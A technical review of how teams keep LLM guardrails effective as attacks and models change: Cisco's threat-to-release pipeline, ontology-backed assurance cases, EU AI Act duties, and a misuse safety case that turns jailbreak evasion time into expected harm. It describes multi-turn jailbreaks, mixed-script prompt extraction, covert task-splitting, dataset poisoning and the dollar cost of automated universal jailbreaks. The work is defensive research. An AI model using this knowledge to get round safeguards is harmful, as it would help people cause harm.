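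Sangfor requires a person to confirm each threat before an update begins. Ming and colleagues write that they keep this step partly to make poisoning harder. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) instead maintains its store of known attacks without human intervention. It searches for public jailbreak datasets and uses their popularity as a sign of quality. Someone who made a mislabelled dataset popular might therefore be able to influence what GuardrailAgent blocks.

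Updates can gradually raise the false refusal rate even when the labels are correct. Suppose each update raises it by 0.02 percentage points, too little for most tests to detect. After 15 updates, the guardrail would block 30,000 more of every 10 million harmless exchanges. The team could reset the threshold after each update, as Peng and colleagues did, but it would still need to test each release on recent harmless traffic and on every earlier attack in its collection.

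### From a threat report to a release

An account of how to organise this work comes from Cisco, which sells guardrails to other companies. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, describe a system that collects research papers and security reports every night. It gives each report a priority from 0 to 5:

$$P=\frac{T+0.5M+S+0.5E}{3}$$

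T is the priority of the attack technique, M the priority of the models it affects, and S the credibility of the source. E is higher when the attack is easy to carry out and when Cisco could easily write a rule or find training data for it. A report with T = 5, M = 4, S = 2 and E = 4 would score about 3.7. High-scoring reports go to an analyst, who checks a summary written by a language model.

If the attack has a recognisable form, the analyst writes a rule that matches particular text patterns. Cisco runs the rule against its stored prompts to see what it would newly block, tests it with the rest of the guardrail, and then releases it to customers gradually. The rule is a temporary measure, and the experiment by Peng and colleagues suggests why. Rules in that experiment worked well against observed attacks but less well against altered ones.

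Meanwhile, the team adds the technique to a program that applies it to a range of harmful requests to produce training data for the next version of the detection model. Several language models and human reviewers label the data. Swanda and colleagues point out that the labels on harmless prompts have to be more accurate than the guardrail needs to be. If a company wants to block no more than 0.1% of harmless exchanges, it can't rely on data in which 1% of the harmless prompts are mislabeled.

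Cisco takes days or weeks to release a new detection model. After offline tests, Cisco runs the model in shadow mode, where it scores real traffic but doesn't block anything. Staff compare its decisions with the current version's and then move customers over in stages. Every version stays unchanged after release, and the previous one remains available, so Cisco can switch back immediately if the new one blocks too much.

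This process addresses several weaknesses of automatic retraining. Shadow mode can reveal a rise in false refusals before customers notice it, and human review makes bad labels less likely. But the process is slower, and a team may depend on the temporary rule for weeks while it waits for a better model. The vendor's own account gives no detection rates, false refusal rates or response times, so it can't show how well the process works.

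### A fixed model behind a changing guardrail

AdaptiveGuard's tests don't include a model behind the guardrail. Yang and colleagues count an attack as stopped if the guardrail labels the prompt unsafe, and they don't check whether the attack would have worked. The 100% may therefore include attacks that a particular model would have refused or failed to understand. Another model might decode Base64 easily and be more exposed to the attacks the guardrail misses.

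Peng and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded against complete systems, but the three models stayed the same while the filters changed. For each model, they also left out any strategy that never worked on it. One of the six strategies, which fills the prompt with many examples of harmful answers, always failed against GPT-4o, so the filter for GPT-4o received no training on it. That was sensible for GPT-4o, but if a developer then replaced it with a model vulnerable to this strategy, the gap in the filter's training would start to matter, even though nobody had changed the filter or invented a new attack.

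## An assurance case built on a shared record of attacks and defences

A developer who replaced GPT-4o would spot this gap only if somebody had recorded which strategy the filter's training left out, and why. In 2024, researchers at fortiss, a research institute in Munich, and IBM Research Europe proposed a method for recording and using such facts. They would store attacks, defences and test results in one database and link the entries to a structured argument that the system is robust. When a new attack appeared, a query would find the claims it threatened.

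*Towards Assurance of LLM Adversarial Robustness using Ontology-Driven Argumentation* (Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues, 2024) describes the database. The same team developed the argument in more detail in the paper by Momcilovic and colleagues that defines attacks broadly. The problem is real, but the team demonstrated the method only on small examples, and the argument covers only models that receive no further training.

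### Knowledge in code, logs and people's heads

Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues point out that much of what engineers know about attacks and defences is in data, code, documents and people's heads. Tacit knowledge is especially easy to lose. Suppose an engineer sets a filter's threshold at 0.8 because, at 0.7, it blocked too many customers who mixed Japanese and English. If the code contains only the number, her successor may lower it to catch a new attack and start blocking those customers again.

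Different kinds of knowledge are hard to combine, because even two figures with the same name may not be comparable. Google's tests on Gemini and the retest of twelve defences used different methods, and a spreadsheet with one column for "attack success rate" would hide that difference.

The researchers' example is the multi-turn jailbreak, which a Microsoft team described in 2024. The attacker starts with a harmless question and moves towards the forbidden one over several messages. A filter that checks one message at a time may not flag any of them. To redesign their defences, engineers would have to study the attack and the conversation history, compare prompts with responses, and look for patterns across turns. They would then have to decide which checks to run on each turn and which on the whole conversation. In a large company, the information they need may be split among several teams.

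### Public catalogues of attacks

Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues also write that language models have no equivalent of CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public list that gives each known software flaw its own number, but this claim was too strong even in 2024. MITRE, the non-profit that runs CVE, also maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, including prompt injection and jailbreaks. OWASP, a software-security foundation, published a list of the ten main risks for language-model applications in 2023 and revised it for 2025, ranking prompt injection first both times. In January 2024, NIST published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, with Apostol Vassilev as lead author, and updated it in March 2025.

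These catalogues give engineers common names for kinds of attack, along with examples and countermeasures. They aren't designed to record how often a technique works against a particular version of a model behind a particular guardrail, which a developer needs to know after a change.

CVE covers some flaws in products built on language models. EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker extract data through Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending a malicious email, is listed as CVE-2025-32711. A CVE number suited EchoLeak because the flaw was in one product, which Microsoft could fix. A jailbreak technique may work on many models at different rates, and retraining may lower those rates without bringing them to zero. An entry that marked a jailbreak "fixed" would therefore be misleading unless it named the model, the guardrails and the remaining success rate.

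### Storing a test as triples

An ontology is a machine-readable vocabulary of things and the relations between them. The 2024 paper's ontology stores each fact as a triple of subject, predicate and object, such as "Llama-2-7B-chat", "is vulnerable to", "extraction attack". An extraction attack gets a model to reveal its hidden instructions.

The researchers filled their ontology with results from Geiping and colleagues, who had found that particular characters in harmless-looking prompts could make open models swear or reveal their instructions. One entry describes an extraction attack that mixes Chinese and English characters. It links the attack to the model, the constraint under which the attack works (the use of Chinese characters) and a success rate of 0.5.

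The published structure is very simple, and a working version would need more. A success rate depends on the attack, the model, the guardrail and the threshold together, but a triple can connect only two things. One solution is to give every test its own entry and attach the details to it. An invented example might look like this:

| Subject | Predicate | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Test 17 | uses attack | Mixed-script extraction |
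| Test 17 | targets model | Model version 1 |
| Test 17 | runs behind | Character filter |
| Test 17 | has threshold | 0.8 |
| Test 17 | has attacker type | Fixed |
| Test 17 | has success rate | 0.02 |

The row for attacker type lets a query leave out static results when a claim concerns attackers who adapt.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

The database also contains an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Companies in fields such as nuclear power, healthcare and car manufacturing use assurance cases to convince regulators that their systems are safe. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) traces the practice back more than fifty years.

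The researchers wrote their assurance case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard way of drawing such arguments. A goal is a claim, such as "the system resists automated attacks". A strategy describes how a claim breaks down into smaller ones, for example by common patterns of attack. Solutions, at the bottom of the diagram, are references to evidence such as test results. A context limits where a claim applies, and a justification gives the reason for a choice.

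The cases also contain defeaters, which are new facts or counterclaims that undermine part of an assurance case. One of the team's cases, for tasks in ordinary language, includes the counterclaim that certain sets of characters can lead the model to reveal its instructions. The developer must answer this counterclaim with a further claim and new evidence, or accept that part of the argument has failed.

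Because the argument and the record of attacks share a database, a solution can link directly to the success rate in the record. If someone enters a worse result, a query can find every claim that relied on the old one.

Later tests show that the wording of a claim can determine whether it holds. The natural-language case includes a claim that the system can withstand automatic attacks, such as those found by gradient-based search, and supports it with a perplexity filter and a paraphrasing filter. The perplexity filter in Wang and colleagues' benchmark missed most prompts with machine-made suffixes, so this filter is now weak support for the claim. In Google's tests on Gemini 2.0, paraphrasing worked well against random tokens but not against TAP's persuasive English. If "automatic attacks" includes TAP, this result defeats the claim, though a narrower claim about random tokens would still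 hold.

### Five layers of guardrails and a sixth to manage them

Momcilovic and colleagues sort defences by where they act between the user and the final use of an answer.

| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| Interface | Access controls, tests that block bots, limits on length, warnings to users |
| Input detection | Filters, protective instructions, rewriting the prompt, a second model as judge |
| The model itself | Adversarial training, unlearning, training on human feedback |
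| Output detection | Keyword filters, human review, a second model as judge |
| Later use | Confidence levels, tools for checking an answer, running code in isolation |

The outermost layers are easy to forget because they don't detect attacks. Requiring an account makes repeated attempts easier to trace, and running generated code in isolation limits the damage if every earlier check fails.

The sixth layer, for reasoning and reporting, manages the other five. Its reasoning part evaluates guardrails over time and sets the rules for changing them. Its reporting part collects complaints and bug reports from users, and gives test results and incident reports to auditors and authorities. The assurance case belongs in this layer. If the layer fails, incidents can go unnoticed even when the other guardrails work as designed.

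*Knowledge-Augmented Reasoning for EUAIA Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) describes an early prototype of this arrangement. The prototype combined GPT-2, a few simple detectors and a graph database. Detectors that aren't in use would also score the prompts, so the developer could check whether a different combination would have caught more attacks. The design also sends unusual outputs to the model's developer, who can use them for adversarial training.

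This covers only one direction of the dependence between the defences. Failures that get past the guardrail help retrain the model, but none of the design's 19 actions retests the detectors after the model changes. A developer could add a retest, because the design allows any rule to trigger a new evaluation. The team left evaluating the prototype itself to future work.

### From a quick filter to a retrained model

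Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues suggest a three-stage repair for the character attacks. The engineer first adds a crude filter that blocks prompts containing characters reported to be risky. Over the following weeks, the team runs harmless and adversarial prompts through the system and adjusts the filter based on the results. In the longer term, the team retrains the model so that those characters no longer cause trouble. The researchers consider retraining more secure than filtering but slower and more expensive.

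The plan is sensible, but the crude filter may refuse many legitimate requests. If it blocks Chinese characters, it also blocks everyone who writes in Chinese. The record should therefore include false refusals from the start, or the team may judge the filter only by the attacks it stops.

A firm that uses someone else's model can't carry out the last stage itself. Momcilovic and colleagues suggest that such a firm restrict what users can do until it has a better solution. They also foresee removing guardrails that are no longer needed, which would first require testing the retrained model without them.

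The method also works for translating code, where an innocent request may lead to harm. In the researchers' example, a user asks a model to translate a short function from C++ to Python. The function calculates a factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to a given number. Suppose the C++ version accepts only whole numbers from zero upwards and calls itself with the next lower number until it reaches zero. Python doesn't enforce such a limit unless the programmer writes a check, so a literal translation could receive −1, never reach zero and keep calling itself until the program fails.

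The assurance case for this task has a claim for each of three defences. A perplexity filter looks for strange input, one check on the output looks for malicious code injections, and another looks for missing input validation, as in the factorial function. The counterclaim to the last claim is that someone could cause trouble by supplying a wrong or manipulated value.

The right response depends on what the output check finds. If the translation is merely vulnerable, the system can deliver it with a warning and a suggested repair, but it can withhold a translation that contains malicious code. Blocking both would make the assistant much less useful to programmers, whose code often has flaws.

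Claims about code are also easier to support than claims about conversation, because a program can run the original and translated code on the same inputs and compare the results. No comparable test can settle whether a paragraph is harmful. Momcilovic and colleagues still list unusual edge cases and sudden changes of context as ways an attacker might get past the checks on code.

### What happens when a new attack arrives

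An invented example shows how the record and the argument could work together. A company runs its own copy of an open model, M1, behind an output filter, F1. Its assurance case claims that no jailbreak in the record succeeds in more than 2% of tests. The query looks for gaps in the evidence for a claim g:

$$U(g)=\{a\in A_g:\ \text{no test of } a \text{ on } (m,F,\tau)\}$$

A_g is the set of attacks the claim covers, m is the current version of the model, F is the current set of filters and τ their thresholds. If U(g) contains any attack, the evidence is incomplete.

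| Event | Model | Filters | Attack A | Attack B | Status of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B enters the record | M1 | F1 | 2% | no test | in doubt |
| Team tests B | M1 | F1 | 2% | 40% | defeated |
| Team adds an input filter | M1 | F1, F2 | at most 2% | 4% | defeated |
| Team retrains the model | M2 | F1, F2 | no test | no test | in doubt |
| Team tests both attacks | M2 | F1, F2 | 6% | 1% | defeated |
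| Team retrains F1 | M2 | new F1, F2 | 1.5% | 1% | supported |

When an analyst first enters attack B, the query returns no tests of it. The lack of testing puts the claim in doubt but doesn't yet defeat it, because B may not work on this system. The test result of 40% is the defeater. Any broader claim that relies on this one now needs revision too.

The input filter F2 is the quick repair. After the team adds it, the query also flags attack A, which nobody has tested behind F2. F2 only blocks prompts and never changes them, so it can't help A succeed, and the team can keep the old figure as an upper limit. But a claim about false refusals would need new evidence, since F2 probably blocks some harmless conversations that F1 allowed.

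Retraining the model removes the basis for both results, so the tests are run again. Attack A got a harmful answer from M1 40% of the time, and F1 caught 95% of those answers, so the joint rate was 0.40 × 0.05 = 2%. The attack gets a harmful answer from the retrained M2 only 30% of the time, but these answers read differently from M1's, and F1 catches only 80% of them. The joint rate is now 0.30 × 0.20 = 6%, three times what it was, even though the model resists the attack better and F1 hasn't changed.

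A team would miss this if it retested a filter only when the filter itself changed, so the record has to link each test of an output filter to the model that wrote the answers. Once the company retrains F1 on answers from M2, F1 catches 95% again and the rate falls to 1.5%.

### A tool that can run some of these queries

A tool from a later project led by the same researcher supports most of the steps in this example. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) turns the whole GSN standard into an ontology with 58 logical rules, which is available for free. It uses the adversarial robustness of language models as its example.

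The tool has separate flags for "in doubt", which prompts the developer to check part of an argument, and "defeated", which means that all connected parts need revision. Some rules pass a failure on automatically, so that, for example, any claim that depends on an invalidated assumption loses its valid status. Repairing one part doesn't automatically restore the rest.

The researchers wrote queries for 15 questions that engineers, security specialists or auditors might ask. One query finds the claims that a "jailbreak" defeater affects. Others attach a defeater when someone adds a new adversarial sample, list claims that lack evidence, or find the claims tied to a particular model. The last could help with retraining by finding the parts of the argument to revisit when the model changes.

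Some of the queries are crude. The jailbreak query searches the text of each defeater for the word "jailbreak", so it would miss an entry that described the same attack as "multi-turn persuasion". Another query lists evidence more than 180 days old, but age is a poor guide to whether evidence still applies. A test from yesterday is out of date if the company retrained the model this morning, and a year-old result may still hold if the system hasn't changed. It would be better to check whether the evidence came from the current versions of the model and guardrail.

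More seriously, the tool doesn't check whether a statement is true or makes sense. An engineer could attach a test of image filters to a claim about emails, and the graph would still show the claim as having evidence. Someone who understands both has to judge whether the test supports the claim.

### Would it work in a real product?

None of the team's publications reports a trial on a deployed product. The 2024 examples use a toy function and results from other people's experiments, and the researchers acknowledge that they entered the arguments by hand. In a message to the GSN community, Bueno Momcilovic describes the later tool's query system and interface as "a workbench for experimentation". It is still unknown whether the tool saves engineers time or catches outdated evidence they would have missed.

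Manual entry could be the biggest obstacle. According to *LLMs as Judges*, creating and maintaining assurance cases can take several months, and the documents often run to hundreds of pages. A record of attacks would need updates much more often than an argument about a railway signal. If engineers fall behind, the graph may look complete but lack the latest attacks. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues say that any assurance case can create false confidence when people manage it badly.

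Language models could take over some of the work. *LLMs as Judges* proposes having them review assurance cases against formal rules. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) concerns defeaters that language models write, and *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) applies automatic generation to another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act. These methods could make entries quicker to write, but a plausible but wrong defeater would waste a team's time, and a missing one could leave a false claim in place. Cisco has an analyst check each machine-written threat summary, and an assurance case would need a similar step.

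The rules need maintenance too. Goyal, Kamath and Sunder (2026) work with 63 rules for flagging risks in industrial AI, and note that adding a new risk condition means validating the whole set again.

A simpler alternative is to rerun every test after every change. Chen, Peng and colleagues' automated search is practical to rerun this often, so a team that relied only on tests like it could replace all its results each time and wouldn't need a graph to find the outdated ones. The graph is more useful for evidence that is too expensive to renew after every change, such as the human red-teaming of Anthropic's classifiers. The team then has to decide which changes are large enough to invalidate the earlier results. A strict rule would discard the red-teaming after every minor adjustment to the model, while a loose one would keep it even after the model had changed in ways that matter. The ontology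 can apply either rule, but the team would need experiments to choose between them.

The restriction to models that receive no further training is a bigger problem for the argument than for the database. Momcilovic and colleagues exclude continued training, yet the staged plan in their other paper ends with adversarial retraining. The assurance case therefore covers the first two stages but not retraining, when the defences begin to affect each other most. A developer could treat each retrained model as a new product with its own version number and mark all the old evidence for review, as in the example above. This would work for occasional releases but would be hard to sustain for a model updated every few days.

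The claim in the example also covers only jailbreaks in the record. A claim about the results of adaptive tests would help, though its evidence would depend on the test attacker's strength. The graph does not estimate how much harm could result if a claim were defeated, which would require numerical estimates of risk.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The researchers also designed the assurance case to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues, 2024) lists 23 duties related to safety, security or robustness. Many depend on words such as "appropriate" or "suitable", and the technical standards that would define them didn't exist yet. A company therefore has to argue that its measures are good enough for its own setting, and it can write down that argument in an assurance case.

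Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* describes the lack of standards as one of the concerns that led the European Commission to propose the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed part of the Act. The original date for high-risk systems in general was 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, those used in fields such as employment, education and migration now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. The duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since 2 August 2025, and according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment didn't withdraw anything already in force.

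| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15(5) | Providers of high-risk systems | Protection against adversarial attacks and data poisoning | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Adversarial testing, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports and cybersecurity | 2 August 2025 |
| 73 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Reports of serious incidents and investigation of their causes | Probably the same dates as Article 15(5) |

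The date for Article 73 is less certain. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* records a grace period for incident reporting. Since Article 73 covers high-risk systems, it probably has little practical effect until the other rules for those systems apply.

Momcilovic and colleagues understate what the Act requires of model developers. They write that it "does not regulate the models themselves" and that a developer who only supplies the model has duties "largely limited to factsheets". But Article 55 requires companies whose models carry systemic risk (roughly, the most capable ones) to attack their own models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The paper does mention additional requirements for such models, and the team's own list of 23 duties includes adversarial testing under Article 55, so the remark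 about factsheets is best read as describing less capable models.

When a firm builds on another company's model that has systemic risk, the supplier must already test the model against attacks, and the firm can ask for the results as evidence for its own assurance case. Those tests may not include the firm's filters, though, and Article 15 of the EU AI Act makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for keeping the whole system robust throughout its life. If the supplier releases a new version of the model, the firm needs new evidence for the model and filters together.

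Under the amended EU AI Act, the EU's AI Office has exclusive power to supervise systems based on a general-purpose model from the same provider, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Having a single authority in charge should make it easier for a regulator to examine adversarial training and guardrails together.

The law and the assurance case define an incident differently. Momcilovic and colleagues count any unintended output that reaches a user. A serious incident under the Act involves consequences such as death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. A provider would need to report far fewer incidents than it recorded. But its records of smaller incidents could still help it investigate a serious one, because it has to establish whether its system caused the harm, so it needs to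 know which model, filters and thresholds were running at the time.

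## A safety case that estimates misuse risk during deployment

The assurance case in the last example failed whenever a recorded jailbreak succeeded in more than 2% of tests, but nothing connected that threshold to the harm attackers might do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a developer could use red-team results to estimate expected harm per year. The developer updates the estimate during deployment and acts before it crosses a set limit.

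The team included researchers from UK AISI and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They wrote the safety case for a hypothetical developer, so it contains no measurements of a real product. Several of its inputs are guesses about people who want to cause mass harm, so the method is better for showing how quickly a developer must react to a new jailbreak than how large the risk is.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

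The attacker in this safety case has little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Only people who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm count as making an attempt.

Specialists write a set of harmful requests that covers the path to the harm. Red-teamers then try to get answers from the assistant with its safeguards in place. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant's answer without safeguards) and records how many requests each red-teamer fulfils over time. The developer then combines and extrapolates these records to estimate E(r), the time an attacker needs to get past the safeguards for r requests.

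Specialists also estimate a, the number of attempts per year, and D, the average damage from a successful one. They estimate how long novices would persist, written as a probability density f_T(t), and the chance p(t) that an attempt lasting t hours succeeds. The risk in a situation A is then

$$R(A)=a\,D\int_0^\infty p_A(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

The assistant's contribution, which Clymer and colleagues call uplift, is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant:

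$$U(A_{\text{post}})=R(A_{\text{post}})-R(A_{\text{none}})$$

(Their printed formula for R(A_none) contains the success curve for the unguarded assistant, which must be a slip.)

The red-team result enters through the success curve for the guarded assistant:

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\tfrac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\tfrac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Q is the number of requests a novice makes per hour, and p_pre is the success curve for the unguarded assistant. At two requests an hour, 50 requests take 25 hours. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another 100 hours, the novice needs 125 hours to have the same chance of success. Safeguards therefore reduce risk by making misuse take longer, so some people give up before they succeed.

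The formula can make a guarded assistant look safer than no assistant, because it assumes that novices keep trying to jailbreak the assistant even when they would be more likely to succeed without it. A developer can avoid this by using the higher of the success rates with and without the assistant.

### A shared jailbreak cuts evasion time from 100 hours to 2

Suppose 100 novices make an attempt each year. Each hour of help from the assistant adds one in 100,000 to a novice's chance of success, and nobody succeeds without that help. Each success causes $1 billion of damage, and the developer's limit is $50 million of expected damage per year. At first, it takes 100 hours to get past the safeguards. Then someone posts a universal jailbreak that takes two hours to learn.

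| Novices | Hours each will spend | Total hours of help before the leak | Total hours of help after the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 60 | 0 | 4,060 |
| 25 | 150 | 1,250 | 3,700 |
| 5 | 400 | 1,500 | 1,990 |
| All 100 | | 2,750 | 9,750 |
| **Expected damage per year** | | **$27.5 million** | **$97.5 million** |

Evasion becomes 50 times faster, but the risk rises only about 3.5-fold because the most persistent novices were already evading the safeguards. More than half of the increase comes from the 70 novices who used to give up before they got any help.

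The risk rises gradually after the leak because attempts take weeks or months. Clymer and colleagues simulated this with novices who start at random times. On a chosen day the safeguards fail completely, and the novices continue from where they are, now as fast as with an unguarded assistant. With the example values, the risk took three months to reach the limit, so they judged a one-month response time short enough, though they chose one month arbitrarily.

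In the invented example, suppose the annual risk climbs in a straight line from its old level R₀ to its new level R₁ over L = 180 days. It reaches the limit R_max after

$$t=L\,\frac{R_{\max}-R_0}{R_1-R_0}=180\times\frac{50-27.5}{97.5-27.5}\approx 58\text{ days}$$

The time available starts when the jailbreak spreads, so a developer who notices after three weeks has 37 days left. Small changes to the example make the time much shorter.

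| Change to the example | Days until the risk reaches the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 58 |
| Publicity doubles the number of attempts | 24 |
| The risk climbs over 60 days instead of 180 | 19 |
| The original safeguards took 55 hours to evade, not 100 | 19 |

In each of the last three rows, a one-month response would be too slow. Clymer and colleagues assume that a jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, which seems doubtful for one that spreads on social media. In the last row, safeguards that take 55 hours to evade keep the estimate at $44.5 million, so the developer could release the model but would have little time to deal with a leak.

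A fix also can't take back answers that novices have already saved. Clymer and colleagues limit this problem by assuming that a novice benefits from only a few answers a day. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic similarly expects non-experts to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. But it admits that someone might get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without further help. If so, even a fix within a week could come too late. Clymer and colleagues accept that their approach is hard to justify for harms that need only a few requests.

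### How bans and patches enter the estimate

Constant bans would interrupt the red-teamers' work and make the results erratic, so the developer measures the effect of bans separately. In the main test, red-teamers keep their accounts but are told when they would have been banned, and the developer adds a time penalty to their score. A different team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, and experts adjust this time to account for illegal methods that the team can't try.

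If a new account takes 10 hours and the shared jailbreak triggers five bans, evasion takes 52 hours instead of 2. The estimate falls from $97.5 million to $47.5 million, just under the limit. With three bans, it would be $67.5 million. Bans could give the developer more time to respond after a leak, provided that the jailbreak is easy enough to detect that it triggers them.

The hypothetical developer also retrains the assistant and the classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. During the test, a red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could finish all the requests before the next update, so the developer also updates the safeguards whenever a tester has fulfilled three requests, the most that a novice could use in a day. If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can make variations of each one and give them to different testers to get more cases for measuring how well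 patches work.

Real repairs can take longer. According to Anthropic's report, adjusting its classifiers takes 1 to 10 days in many cases, but responding to an attack that requires a new kind of defence takes weeks to months. These slower repairs might miss even the 58-day deadline, and the developer would then have to restrict access as a last resort. Such restrictions can affect more people than intended. The government's order to suspend Claude Fable 5 covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it had to shut out everyone.

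### Why retraining calls for new tests

The safety case depends on a claim that the tested safeguards are no stronger than those in use. Retraining can make this false, for example if a classifier no longer recognises the new model's harmful answers. Retraining can also raise the risk estimate by making the assistant more capable, even if the safeguards work as well as before. If a retrained assistant gives twice as much help per hour and its safeguards still take 100 hours to evade, the estimate doubles from $27.5 million to $55 million, which is over the limit. The developer therefore needs new capability tests as well as new red-teaming after retraining.

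More capable models aren't reliably better at resisting jailbreaks. Xander Davies of UK AISI, who co-wrote the safety case, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks.

Clymer and colleagues want red-teaming to continue throughout deployment, which keeps the evidence from becoming badly outdated. Daily updates still complicate the testing. A tester working eight hours a day needs more than twelve days for a 100-hour search, and the assistant and classifiers would change about a dozen times during that time. Attackers face the same changes, so the result is fair as an average. But one bad update could weaken the defence for a day or two without affecting the average much, and only a quick automated test of each version would be likely to catch it.

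Tests before release can't replace estimating misuse risk during deployment. Anthropic writes that government bodies, private firms and its own staff attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Amazon's narrower bypass came to light within days of launch.

### Do paid testers resemble attackers?

Clymer and colleagues try to make the red team stronger than the attackers it represents. The developer hires contractors for their skill, pays them a bonus for success and replaces those who do much worse than the others. Contractors hold no shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the model to pass. Members of the public can also take part through a bounty. Testers may attempt the requests in any order, search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets. They can check whether an answer is right using an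 automatic score, as in Anthropic's public challenge.

These conditions make it plausible that the average tester is better than the average novice. However, a novice can use the best jailbreak that anybody shares with them, and the best hobbyist among thousands may find better jailbreaks than every contractor. Testers who are allowed to search forums and black markets can find jailbreaks that are public or for sale, but not those that a small group keeps private.

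The invented example errs in the other direction by counting the time spent on evasion only once. In Anthropic's public challenge, participants who had already answered seven of the eight questions still needed at least three more hours to answer the last. If a shared jailbreak took three hours to adjust for each of 50 requests, evasion would take about 150 hours, not 2. Testers should therefore measure how long a known jailbreak takes to use as well as how long it takes to find.

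### Guesses about rare attackers

No test can measure how many people will attempt a mass-casualty attack next year. The risk estimate is proportional to that number, so if the true figure in the example were 1,000 attempts instead of 100, the original risk would be $275 million. This tenfold error is much larger than the 3.5-fold increase from losing nearly all the safeguards' protection, so careful red-teaming can't make up for a bad guess about the number of attempts.

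In its 2025 report, Anthropic rejects this kind of estimate for weapons risks, arguing that confident numbers aren't yet feasible. Clymer and colleagues call their formula a toy model with very uncertain inputs, but they think it is generally better than no model. They also warn against always choosing the most pessimistic value, because a developer would then get constant false alarms.

Comparisons over time are more reliable than the dollar figures. The 3.5-fold increase in the example depends only on how long people persist and how their chances grow, not on the number of attempts or the damage from each success. Clymer and colleagues also suggest setting the limit at the risk from a less capable model without safeguards. If the developer calculates that limit with the same guesses for a and D, errors in those guesses cancel out and don't change the 58-day figure.

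Experiments could replace some of the other guesses. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should run trials with human participants to measure how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm compared with conventional tools. These trials could improve the success curves, but they can't show how long someone who intends mass murder would persist.

The no-assistant baseline also becomes outdated as other tools improve. Anthropic's proposed jailbreak ratings account for this. For example, a jailbreak that got a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, when the flaw became public. The same jailbreak now rates zero for added capability because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

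### Attacks nobody sees and attacks nobody writes

The estimate can rise during deployment only if the developer learns of a new attack. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) describes attackers who split a dangerous task into small, harmless-looking requests and send them separately. No single request triggers a ban or supplies an example for the next patch. Red-teamers can use the same method, so the main test may measure how long it takes, but a month with no attacks in the logs doesn't show that nobody is using it.

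Automated attacks are a different problem, because the safety case measures evasion in hours of human effort. UK AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers cost about $330. Someone who obtained such a program could do other things while it ran, so even 100 hours of running time would hardly slow them down.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, measures the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. A program combines known jailbreak techniques at random and sends several hundred thousand prompts to four models. For Grok 4.5, finding a jailbreak that covered every domain cost $58, and finding one for hacking alone cost $24. Finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The program found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6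 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

When the program found no successful attack, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the technical report, gives a statistical lower bound on the number of attempts an attacker would need. By a common rule, if 3,000 random attempts all fail, the success rate is probably below 3 in 3,000, so an attacker should expect to need at least 1,000 attempts. The bound applies only to attacks that the program could have produced. FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models.

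The novice in the safety case may have almost $30,000, so they could still afford a search costing $14,000. A better uplift model would include money as well as time, covering both how much evasion requires and how much attackers are willing to spend. It would also have to account for attackers who switch to a competitor's model when the first one is too expensive.

### Indicators that reopen the argument

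*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends that developers plan for repeated assessment from the start. They should state what the safeguards must prevent, list the safeguards, gather evidence, schedule regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the schedule together are good enough. The list should include "maintenance safeguards", which keep the other safeguards effective over time. The guidance sets no numerical limit, but the misuse safety case is one way to set one.

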